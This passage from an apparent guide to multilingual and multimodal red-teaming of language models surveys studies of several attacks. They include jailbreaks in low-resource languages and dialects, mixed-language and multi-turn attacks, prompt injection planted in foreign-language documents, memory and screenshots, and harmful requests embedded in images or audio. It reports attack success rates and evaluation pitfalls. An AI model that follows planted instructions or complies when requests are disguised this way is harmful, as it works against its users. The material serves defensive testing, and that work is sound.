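| Translating English prompts | Requests that the model refuses in English but not elsewhere | A bad translation loses the harmful meaning |
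| Adapting prompts to local circumstances | Harms involving local groups, laws and institutions | The underlying list of harms may still be foreign |
| Having native speakers write prompts | Harms and phrasings with no English original | It is expensive, and the prompts reflect whoever took part |
| Using dialect or informal speech | Failures that formal, written language hides | Few testers and graders know each variety |
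| Transliterating into another script | Filters that depend on the usual spelling | The model may be unable to read the result |
| Mixing languages in one prompt | Failures in everyday mixed speech, and deliberate evasion | Artificial mixtures may resemble nothing people write |

Translation is an easy way to ask the same question in every language, but its errors can be severe. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) found this while building *LinguaSafe*, a set of 45,000 items in 12 languages from Hungarian to Malay. In samples they checked, plain translation by a language model had error rates of 71% for Bengali and 36% for Malay. They then had a model assess each translation for accuracy, local fit and preservation of the harmful intent, and revise the poor ones before people reviewed them. This cut the error rates to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay. A translation tool with its own safety training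 can also refuse or alter unsafe material, as Mustafa and Wu describe ChatGPT doing with some of the material for another benchmark, SafetyBench. A red team that didn't check its translations would be testing its target with weakened attacks.

Adapting prompts to a local culture does not reliably make a test harder. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares English, translated and culturally localised prompts on several open models. Localisation raised the ASR, here the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, for Apertus 8B in every language shown. For the other models it lowered the rate in most languages. The better reason to adapt prompts is to cover harms that the English set lacks, which takes more than changing names. Mustafa and Wu criticise the CultureGuard data set because it replaced American social security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but kept a Western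 list of harms. IndoSafety, by contrast, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of the state philosophy, Pancasila.

Having native speakers write the prompts goes further, but only 8 of the 37 benchmarks in the review rely entirely on this method. The resulting prompts can also overrepresent some groups of speakers. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

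LinguaSafe combines native, translated and adapted material. It tests whether models recognise harmful content in multiple-choice questions and how they respond to ordinary prompts. The results are combined into a vulnerability score, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 16.5 in Russian, 24.5 in Bengali and 30.5 in Hungarian. Hungarian has far more training text than Bengali, so the amount of text does not fully explain the differences. Some items come from local forums and local law, so the questions also vary between languages, and part of any gap may reflect harder questions. To compare languages, a red team needs a core set of matched prompts, and it can add native ones to find failures that the core set would miss.

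Dialect is the largest omission. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 18 use only the standard written form of each language. In IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. An assistant that handles office email would receive messages in the informal varieties every day.

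Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, built SGToxicGuard around the way people in Singapore speak. It covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with English for comparison. In three separate tasks, models reply to a hateful remark, fill a blank in a hateful sentence (where the safe choice is "I am not sure"), and turn a hateful statement into an engaging tweet. The first and third tasks have between 1,581 and 2,563 items per language. Two of the six models were specially trained for Southeast Asian languages, but this did not make them reliably safer. One of them, SeaLLM, gave hateful replies to 14.64% of the Tamil remarks and 2.89% of the English ones.

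The other regional model, SEA-LION, gave hateful replies to 0.11% of the Tamil remarks. When Hu and colleagues put two examples of hateful dialogue before each remark, the rate rose to 58.42% in Tamil and 61.52% in Chinese, compared with 8.78% in English. A test that used only plain prompts would have ranked SEA-LION among the safest models in Tamil. GPT-4o mini stayed below 1% in every language, with or without the examples, though it also graded the replies.

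People transliterate and mix languages in everyday writing, and attackers use both as techniques. Dan and colleagues report that both can weaken filters and refusals. Mustafa and Wu describe CSRT, a benchmark for mixed-language attacks, in which mixing languages within a sentence raised attack success by 46.7% over English alone, and success grew with the number of languages. Few people mix many languages at once, so a red team should report attacks that do so separately from the two-language mixtures the system's users write.

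A multilingual test should also include harmless mixed-language prompts, because a filter that blocks most harmless prompts can look excellent in a test containing only attacks. CSRT tested a type of filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it wrongly blocked 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries and 87.1% of harmless Bengali ones.

### When the model does not understand

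Suppose the company opens an office in Lagos and has to choose between two models for its email assistant. The red team sends each model 100 requests in Yoruba for something harmful, such as a threatening message to a colleague, and sorts the replies into three groups. A refusal shows that the model understood and declined. Harmful compliance means that it wrote the threat. The third group contains replies that miss the request altogether, for example by repeating it or talking about something else. The invented results are as follows:

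| | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| **Model B** | 75 | 20 | 5 |

The company would choose Model A if it looked only at ASR per prompt, which is 8% for A and 20% for Model B, but A's figure is low because it understood only ten requests. It complied with eight of those, or 80%, while B understood 95 and complied with 20, or 21%. If an update taught A to understand Yoruba as well as B does and its compliance rate stayed the same, its ASR would be 76%. That projection is rough, because ten requests are a small sample and may have been the easiest to follow. The test provides almost no evidence that A is safe in Yoruba, and A would also be useless to the Lagos office.

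In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 harmful prompts in English, taking 172 from existing collections and writing 228 new ones specific to Nigeria. The prompts covered abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes, with 100 for each. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the prompts into Nigerian Pidgin by hand. Each prompt stated its harmful aim openly in a single message. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed understanding.

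The results come from a sample of 2,160 replies, about 120 for each model in each language. The figures in each cell are for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order:

| Model | Refused (%) | Harmful reply (%) | Understood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
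| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

Qwen3 had the lowest rate of harmful replies in Yoruba, at 1% against Gemini's 6%, but it understood only 8% of the prompts. Gemini understood 92% and refused more than half. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, Qwen3 understood 87% of the prompts and gave harmful replies to 28%. GPT-4o mini failed in a more familiar way, understanding most of the Yoruba prompts but refusing almost none, and it gave harmful replies more than twice as often as in English.

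Some of the comprehension scores are odd. The annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the annotators may have counted its refusals as failures to understand, although they evidently counted Gemini's refusals as understanding. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful replies (11%) than it understood prompts (8%), possibly because it sometimes repeated abusive prompts word for word. A red team can avoid such overlaps by giving each reply a single label, with a separate label for harmful text produced without understanding.

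Adding harmless prompts as a control would help too, because all 400 of these prompts asked for something harmful and so can't show how well the models handle ordinary Yoruba requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs harmful prompts with matching harmless ones, which reveals models that understand little or refuse too much. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, had an attack success rate near or below 1% on English, translated and localised prompts, but it also refused more harmless requests than any other model tested.

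Test results can also mislead when a model only partly understands a language. A model may follow a simple request in Bengali but not a long role-play meant to trick it. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that, on jailbreaks of this kind, refusal rates were higher in Bengali than in English by 27.8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. Replies that did not refuse were also less harmful outside English. The paper attributes this to the models following the role-play less competently, and recommends reporting results for direct requests and jailbreaks separately. Its limit of 768 tokens per answer also cut off more of the non-English replies, because those scripts use more tokens for the same content, so some answers may have stopped before they reached the harmful part.

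The language of the reply can also affect how often an attack succeeds. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), Punjabi prompts about illegal activity succeeded 68.89% of the time when the model could choose its language, and 82.22% when the prompt told it to answer in English. An attacker could add that instruction, so a test that accepts only Punjabi replies may understate the risk.

### Single prompts and longer conversations

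The Yoruba prompts were single messages, but an attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested both approaches in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They machine-translated existing English attacks, translated them back into English, and kept only those that stayed closest to the original. This left 47 of 314 single prompts and 55 of 537 conversations. The remaining attacks probably use simpler language than those removed, so the results may not hold for more elaborate attacks.

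Single prompts mostly failed. Only DeepSeek V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% in any language, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Conversations did far better, but English was at least as dangerous as most of the other languages:

| Language | Harmful outcomes in machine-translated conversations, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| English (original) | 52.7% to 83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% to 78.2% |
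| Swahili | 41.8% to 70.9% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% to 58.2% |
| isiZulu | 21.8% to 58.2% |

Besides the number of turns, the two tests differ in where their prompts came from. The conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already worked on other models in English, while the single prompts were just harmful questions. The isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations also drew more irrelevant or garbled replies, so their lower rates may again be due to models failing to understand.

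Marx and Dunaiski then gave the opening messages to native speakers, who corrected the language and continued the conversation in their own way for up to ten messages. Averaged over all five languages, harmful outcomes rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The increase was 20.0 percentage points in Afrikaans, 12.7 in isiZulu, 12.3 in isiXhosa and 1.0 in Swahili, which had only one tester. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but harmful outcomes also rose by 15.3 points in English, which needed no translation. Much of the gain therefore probably came from people reacting to what the model said, as an adaptive attacker would.

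Success rates also varied by tester, ranging from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers. That spread was wider than the gap between most of the languages. A red team with one native speaker per language could easily mistake that person's skill for a property of the language.

These models are old, and newer ones do not always show a language gap. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Qwen3.5, like GPT-OSS, stayed near or below 1% ASR on all three kinds of prompt. The gap can also disappear in tests of agents. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how far agents get with harmful tasks over several turns. On its 100-point scale, Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0 in English, 46.3 in French, 48.7 in Hindi and 46.6 in Telugu. Both models in that comparison helped with harmful tasks about as readily in English as in the other languages, so similar scores do not mean that either was safe.

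### Other languages inside hostile content

An indirect prompt injection can involve up to three languages, since the user, the document and the hidden instruction may each use a different one. A stranger might send the email assistant a message in Swahili with an English instruction inside it, or the reverse. A user who asks for a summary because they can't read Swahili will also find it hard to notice that something is wrong with the summary.

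*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant content in an agent's long-term memory, tests one of these combinations. It places English attacks in documents in 20 other languages, with ten documents per language. Without added defences, the stronger of its two attacks worked in 99.5% of cases on GPT-5.5, 90.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference in language evidently gives little protection, even though an English instruction should stand out in a foreign-language document.

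Hostile instructions in the other language have had less testing. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests agents with deception attempts in Chinese and English, with and without prompt injection, and finds that the ranking of the models changes substantially between the two languages. The effect of injection also varied by model. In English, it raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 43.1% to 72.5% and lowered it on GLM-5 from 53.7% to 23.8%. The two sets of scenarios are not exact translations (the English ones use dollar amounts, for instance), so language may not explain all of the change in ranking. Chinese is also a high-resource language, and neither study shows how models would respond to an instruction in Yoruba or Tamil.

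To find out, the red team could start with the all-English test from the previous section and change one language at a time. If the attack stops working once the instruction is in Yoruba, the team should repeat the control run in Yoruba, with the user asking for the same action. It should also run the test with the product's filters on and off. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists multilingual prompt injection as a separate type of failure because screening designed for English can miss the instruction. A model may be no more likely to follow a hostile instruction in Yoruba than in English, yet receive far more hostile text if the filter lets it through.

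### Industry guidance and government exercises

The Forum, an industry body of AI companies, published this guidance in July 2026. The guidance covers models helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but much of it applies to any multilingual test. It recommends that native speakers produce the attacks, and that testers examine the model and the finished product separately to tell which one failed. It also recommends reporting results by language, dialect, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often graders disagreed. A single average could hide the fact that a filter works in Singlish but fails in Tamil.

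The guidance is harder to follow in dangerous subjects. Testing whether a model will help with biological weapons requires people who know both the biology and the language, and for many languages there may be very few. Every translator or online translation service that handles the prompts could leak them, and export controls may also restrict who can see the prompts. The Forum offers no measurements of its own, so its advice is best read as a summary of what companies consider good practice.

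Governments can assemble speakers of many languages more easily than most companies can. The Forum describes a red-teaming challenge organised by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tried to draw out stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times, exposing biases about places, ethnic groups and gender that were specific to their communities. The count shows that such failures were easy to find, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

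AI safety institutes and other government bodies have also tested models together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. People reviewed the replies in each language, and their judgement overrode the automated grader's. An acceptable reply had to be relevant as well as safe, so nonsense did not automatically pass.

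Acceptable replies were somewhat less common outside English, but the results for every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. The gap is much smaller than the one Aziz and colleagues found, perhaps because most of the ten languages have more training text and some of the prompts were harmless. Each result came from a single run. The jailbreak test also put the developer's instructions and the attack into one message, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would prioritize a real system prompt over its user in each language.

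Vij and colleagues also found that literal translation was not enough. Some translated prompts kept English names, which accidentally made them mixed-language. In several languages, including Malay and Swahili, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A check that looked only for refusal phrases at the start of a reply could count these replies as safe.

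The same network has since tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with separate analyses for eight languages, including Hindi, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Fraud and leaks are much closer to the risks the email assistant faces than harmful questions typed into a chat box are.

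## Testing with images and audio

The email assistant will also have to open attachments such as scanned invoices and voice messages. A red team that has tested a sentence as text can't assume the assistant will treat it the same way in a picture or a recording. The assistant's response depends largely on how the application passes the content to the model.

### How an image or recording reaches the model

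Suppose a supplier sends a scanned invoice and the user asks, "How much do we owe?" Some applications run the scan through optical character recognition (OCR), software that transcribes the text in an image, so the language model receives only text. Other applications pass the scan to a model that accepts images. That model converts the picture into lists of numbers and processes them together with the user's question. No transcript exists unless the developer adds a step to make one.

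A speech recogniser can transcribe a voice message for a text model, or a model can process the sound directly. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) note in *RedVox* that direct processing is faster and keeps features of speech, such as tone, that a transcript loses.

A text-only filter can check a transcript just as it checks an email. But if a user sends a scanned invoice straight to the model and asks "How much do we owe?", the filter checks only the question and lets the request through, whatever the invoice contains. If the user also asks the question aloud and the model processes audio directly, the filter has no text to check.

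In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) suggest running OCR on incoming images so that ordinary text filters can check the words in them. This would not help with a photograph that contains no words, and the transcript may differ from how the model reads the same page. Before attacking, a red team should therefore find out how the system routes each type of file and whether the filter receives a transcript. The team can check this with a harmless scan containing an invented phrase, which will appear in the filter's log if the filter received it.

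The route also affects whether the model follows a hostile instruction. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tests planted instructions in three forms, using 89 document sources. Models carried out the planted operation 70.96% of the time when they received the original text, 41.80% with an OCR transcript and 1.11% with an image of the page. So OCR gives the filter text to check, but it also puts the instruction in a form the model is much more likely to follow. An application with OCR and a weak filter could be less safe than one that sends the image straight to the model.

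### Three kinds of test

People use "multimodal attack" for at least three different things, which need separate tests because the attacker and the right response differ.

| Test | Example in the email assistant | Who is responsible | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in another medium | The user photographs a handwritten request for a threatening letter | The user | The assistant refuses, as it would in text |
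| Harm only in the combination | The user attaches a photo taken from a rooftop and writes about wanting a fresh start | The user, who may be in danger rather than hostile | The assistant recognises the risk and responds to it |
| Third-party instruction | A scanned invoice includes a line telling the assistant to forward a contract | The sender | The assistant reports the amount owed and ignores the line |

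Published test sets do not always separate harm contained in the text or image from harm that arises only when the two are combined. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts several of these sets by whether the text and the image are each safe on their own. In FigStep, a widely used set, the harmful request is written inside the image and the text looks innocent. MM-SafetyBench also puts the harm mainly in the image. SIUO pairs texts and images that are safe separately but harmful together, and HoliSafe covers five combinations of safe and unsafe parts.

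Combination tests are hard to write because the text tends to reveal the harm by itself. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which generates such examples to train models, applies a "text-only reader test": the question must look innocent to someone who can't see the image. Its instructions also forbid basing the harm on guesses about what the image shows. A red team can apply the same test to each of its prompts, then check whether the image looks innocent without the text.

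Filters often miss sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. When *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) joined the images in each set into one picture, OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% of the harmful sets, GPT-5.4 59%, Claude Opus 4.6 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%. Gemini also wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe sets, compared with 3% for the moderation service.

### Harmful requests written in images

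Moving a request into an image can make a model much less likely to refuse it. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) compares harmful text with the same harmful content in an image, using 100 FigStep samples and three open reasoning models. All three models received safety guidance with the prompt. The attack success rate per prompt rose from 0% with text to 51.5% with images for LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision.

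Derner and Batistič tested whether this effect depends on the language. They drew three random samples of 140 prompts from AttaQ, a collection of 1,402 harmful English prompts in seven categories. They machine-translated the prompts into Czech, German, Spanish, French, Slovenian and Valencian, and checked some of the translations themselves.

Each prompt appeared as plain text, as text with a jailbreak in the system prompt, as an image, and as an image with the same jailbreak. The images showed the prompt as one line of black text on a white background, and the user sent no other text. Three models answered every prompt in every form and language, which made 11,760 conversations per sample. GPT-4o judged separately whether each reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

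The first table gives the ASR per prompt as a percentage, averaged over the three samples. The figures in each cell are for text, text with jailbreak, image, and image with jailbreak, in that order:

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 / 1 / 5 / 2 | 11 / 21 / 4 / 14 | 2 / 5 / 3 / 5 |
| Spanish | 1 / 1 / 10 / 5 | 2 / 8 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 4 / 2 / 5 |
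| French | 1 / 3 / 13 / 8 | 4 / 7 / 8 / 8 | 1 / 4 / 4 / 8 |
| German | 2 / 2 / 19 / 12 | 5 / 9 / 5 / 12 | 4 / 12 / 7 / 13 |
| Czech | 1 / 1 / 15 / 12 | 4 / 16 / 19 / 28 | 2 / 8 / 22 / 20 |
| Slovenian | 2 / 1 / 21 / 21 | 5 / 10 / 22 / 29 | 9 / 14 / 29 / 26 |
| Valencian | 1 / 2 / 32 / 21 | 3 / 14 / 6 / 13 | 5 / 12 / 16 / 16 |

The refusal rates, in the same order, were:

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
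|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87 / 88 / 81 / 87 | 74 / 66 / 84 / 73 | 87 / 84 / 86 / 84 |
| Spanish | 84 / 86 / 73 / 79 | 85 / 82 / 79 / 78 | 90 / 85 / 88 / 84 |
| French | 80 / 85 / 68 / 78 | 82 / 80 / 76 / 78 | 87 / 83 / 82 / 80 |
| German | 79 / 85 / 61 / 73 | 79 / 76 / 82 / 75 | 84 / 75 / 80 / 76 |
| Czech | 81 / 86 / 67 / 72 | 80 / 69 / 61 / 57 | 86 / 80 / 62 / 69 |
| Slovenian | 79 / 85 / 54 / 57 | 73 / 73 / 53 / 54 | 75 / 73 / 52 / 61 |
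| Valencian | 83 / 86 / 51 / 62 | 85 / 76 / 77 / 75 | 82 / 75 / 70 / 72 |

Without the jailbreak, moving from text to image raised the ASR and lowered the refusal rate in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language. The exceptions were English and German on Llama 4 Scout. Eight of the 19 ASR increases were four percentage points or less, so much of the average effect comes from Czech, Slovenian and Valencian, and from GPT-4.1 mini.

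The jailbreak usually helped text attacks but often made image attacks less successful. On GPT-4.1 mini, it lowered the ASR for images in six languages and left it unchanged in Slovenian. Derner and Batistič suggest that the extra prompt may sometimes have triggered the model's safety training.

### Whether language and medium interact

Because the same prompts appear in every language and form, the design can show whether an image has a larger effect in some languages than in others. For each language, the effect of the medium is

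effect of image = ASR with image − ASR with text.

If language and medium had independent effects, this difference would be about the same in every language. On GPT-4.1 mini, it is 4 points in English and 31 in Valencian. Subtracting the English difference from the Valencian one gives an interaction of 27 points, which neither the language nor the image explains alone. For Qwen2-VL, the same calculation gives an interaction of 19 points in Slovenian and zero in Spanish.

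Subtracting percentages can exaggerate an interaction between image and language when the rates start close to zero, as they do for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 4 Scout provides better evidence because the image lowered its attack success rate by 7 percentage points in English and raised it by 17 in Slovenian, and effects in opposite directions differ on any scale.

A red team that tests languages and images separately can miss attacks that combine them. Suppose one group tested GPT-4.1 mini in all seven languages using plain text, while another tested it with images in English. The first group would find success rates of 1% or 2% and the second 5%, but neither would discover that a Valencian request in an image succeeded 32% of the time.

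Translation quality is a weaker objection here than in a comparison between languages, because the text and the image contained the same translation. Derner and Batistič did not measure how well the models read each language in an image, which is a greater concern. They also ran no significance tests, though results were fairly consistent across the three samples. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, and the models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current products.

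### Prompts written by people

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, obtained a different result with 726 prompts that 26 red-teamers wrote by hand. The prompts concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy. Running every prompt on four models gave 2,904 replies. Seventeen annotators rated the replies on a five-point scale of harm, without knowing which model had produced them or whether the prompt had included an image.

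Pixtral 12B had the highest attack success rate, with about 62% of its replies rated harmful. The rate was 39% for Qwen VL Plus, 19% for GPT-4o and about 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only prompts were slightly more successful overall, although Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to prompts with images.

The mix of prompts probably explains part of the difference from *Beyond Words*. Of the 363 prompts with images, 211 paired a harmless image with harmful text, so a model or filter could still detect the harm from the words. Only 89 put the text inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. Some pairs of text and image versions were also not quite equivalent. In one pair, the text version names a singer whose home address the user wants, while the other includes a picture of a person and leaves the model to identify them.

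In a 2026 follow-up, the team gave the same 726 prompts to newer models from the same four companies. The figures below are the shares of replies rated harmful, first for prompts with images and then for text alone:

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 9% / 30% | GPT-5: 27% / 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 5% / 12% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% / 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 61% / 63% | Pixtral Large: 50% / 60% |
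| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 47% / 31% | Qwen Omni: 35% / 33% |

GPT-4o gave harmful replies much less often to prompts with images than to text prompts, so a company using it might have decided that images needed little testing. After an upgrade to GPT-5, the rate of harmful replies would have tripled for prompts with images and fallen slightly for text. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused outright less often, which left more replies that could be harmful.

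The comparison between model generations has some weaknesses. The number of annotators fell from 17 to 12, and a different group may judge harm more strictly. The follow-up also gives conflicting figures for the older models, and the table uses the set that better fits the original study.

### Spoken requests

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,900 prompts (190 text, 570 image and 1,140 audio). These appear to be about 190 requests in ten forms each, so the test covers far fewer than 1,900 distinct ideas. Of the 190 requests, 100 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 60 more general harms, and 30 the sexual exploitation of children.

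Plain synthetic speech had little success in most categories, but on weapons requests it had an ASR per prompt of 25% on GPT-4o Audio and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simple alterations to the recordings worked far better, with an ASR of up to 74% on GPT-4o Audio and 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable to requests about child exploitation, with an ASR of up to 63.3% (19 of 30), while the other two audio models stayed below 25%. On general harms, most alterations had an ASR below 10%.

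Kumar and colleagues contrast a 0% attack success rate against GPT-4o in text with 74% in audio, but the figures come from different versions, a text-and-image model from August 2024 and an audio model from that October. It is fairer to compare plain and altered speech on the audio model, where the rate rose from 25% to 74%. This suggests that the alterations mattered more than the move to speech.

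The image results varied just as much by model. Altered images had an ASR of up to 89% against the Llama 4 models on weapons requests, compared with a peak of 17% to 24% for GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues built the test set without types of prompt that worked poorly on their target models. The rates therefore show how badly the models can fail, and probably overstate how often a typical image or recording would succeed.

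Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, found much smaller differences when they changed the medium without trying to disguise the request. They delivered 200 harmful requests as text, as images of text, and as synthetic speech where the model accepted it. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | Not accepted |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | Not accepted |
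| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% |

None of GPT-4o's valid replies to the image requests fully complied. Its 71% refusal rate looks like a weakness partly because many of its other replies were unusable, and Wang and colleagues do not count those as refusals. The four models that accepted video versions of the requests refused 90% to 98% of them.

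Wang and colleagues also ran conversations of up to ten turns in which an attacking model adapted its wording. These succeeded far more often than direct text requests, which had drawn full compliance only 3.1% of the time. In 24 comparisons with text-only conversations, switching between media during the conversation never clearly raised the success rate, and in six it clearly lowered it. For these models, at least, a red team would learn more from attackers that adapt than from repeating every prompt in every medium.

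### Real voices, accents and noise

Synthetic speech is cheap to produce but may not sound much like a product's users. Savoldi and colleagues had 52 researchers record harmful requests and stereotypes in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the spoken part, the participant reads the harmful content aloud, and a short written question follows. In the other part, the harmful request is entirely in text and comes with a recording of silence or background noise.

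GPT-5.5 graded the replies of eight models. Voxtral gave unsafe replies 21.9% of the time and Phi-4 Multimodal 16.1%, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. Across all eight models, the rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages, although all five languages are well represented in training data.

GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest rate partly because it misunderstood some requests. Savoldi and colleagues label a reply "safe by accident" if it is harmless only because the model answered a different question. This was true of 9.9% of GPT-Realtime-2's replies, compared with 0.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The Yoruba test had the same problem.

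Attaching a recording with no speech also made most of the open models more likely to give a harmful or borderline reply to the same written request. A test that compares a written prompt with a spoken one would therefore mix the effect of having any audio with the effect of the words in it. Testers can separate the two by also testing the written prompt with a silent recording attached.

The evidence on accents is mixed. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier study in which attacks with synthetic non-native accents succeeded more often than attacks with native accents. In the real English recordings that Savoldi and colleagues collected, the difference between native and non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant for five of the eight models. The sample was small, so a real effect could have gone undetected. The largest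 difference was in GPT-Realtime-2, which misunderstood non-native speakers more often and so gave more replies that were safe by accident.

Recording real people also creates a consent problem that written prompts do not. Savoldi and colleagues asked participants separately for consent to the recording and to its public release, and only half agreed to the release. Of those surveyed, 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable releasing harmful content in their own voice, and more than half felt more responsible for a harmful prompt when they spoke it than when they wrote it. A red team that uses staff voices should also ask for the two kinds of consent separately.

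### Instructions planted by a third party

These tests of spoken requests do not cover voice messages that give the assistant orders its user never intended. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 audio-capable agents with third-party speech mixed into the user's own. They reported an average attack success rate of 69.1% against Gemini 3 Pro in a simulated environment. They note that a tool call in the simulation does not prove that a real product would take the same action.

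For images, Wallace and colleagues built test environments in which GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, faces limits like those on a real outside attacker. In one type, the target is an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. GPT-Red may change only a pre-marked region of the web page, such as a banner advertisement or a user's comment, and cannot alter the browser's controls.

In the other type, the agent retrieves an image through a web or document search, and GPT-Red adds an image to the results or replaces one. A replacement must preserve the facts, labels and values the agent needs to complete the user's request. If the user asks for a total from a financial document, for example, the altered page must still show the correct total. Without this rule, an attacker could make the agent fail by removing the information it needed, and testers could not tell whether a model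 that resisted the attack had also completed the request.

GPT-Red creates these pictures with an image generator and can revise them before submitting the final version, which must consist only of an image. Wallace and colleagues give a coffee receipt as an example of a realistic result, but say that GPT-Red has had less training in environments with images. A failure to break a model with images is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failure with text.

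The result also depends on where the tester measures success. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks on computer-operating agents from the screenshot, through the model's output and the software that turns it into an action, to the effect on the computer. Over 600 cases, the success rate fell from 84.5% to 47.0% to 20.3% at three successive points. An owner who wants to know how often an attack would cause damage needs the last figure, while the first is more useful to a developer who plans to put the same model into different software.

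*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* reports a 1.11% success rate for attacks through page images, whereas attacks through screenshots have been successful. These results are compatible because the tasks and attackers differed. An agent that operates a computer has to act on what it finds on the screen, while an assistant reading a document can usually treat the page as information. *AgentHijack* also used images optimised for the attack. Results from scanned documents are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle a web page.

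### Controls for a fair test

When an image attack fails, the tester has to rule out that the model couldn't read the text. The simplest check is to put a harmless sentence in the image, using the same language, font, size and position as the attack, and ask the model to copy it out. For a recording, the tester can do the same with a harmless sentence in the same voice with the same background noise. A harmless sentence works better than the attack itself because the model might refuse to repeat the attack.

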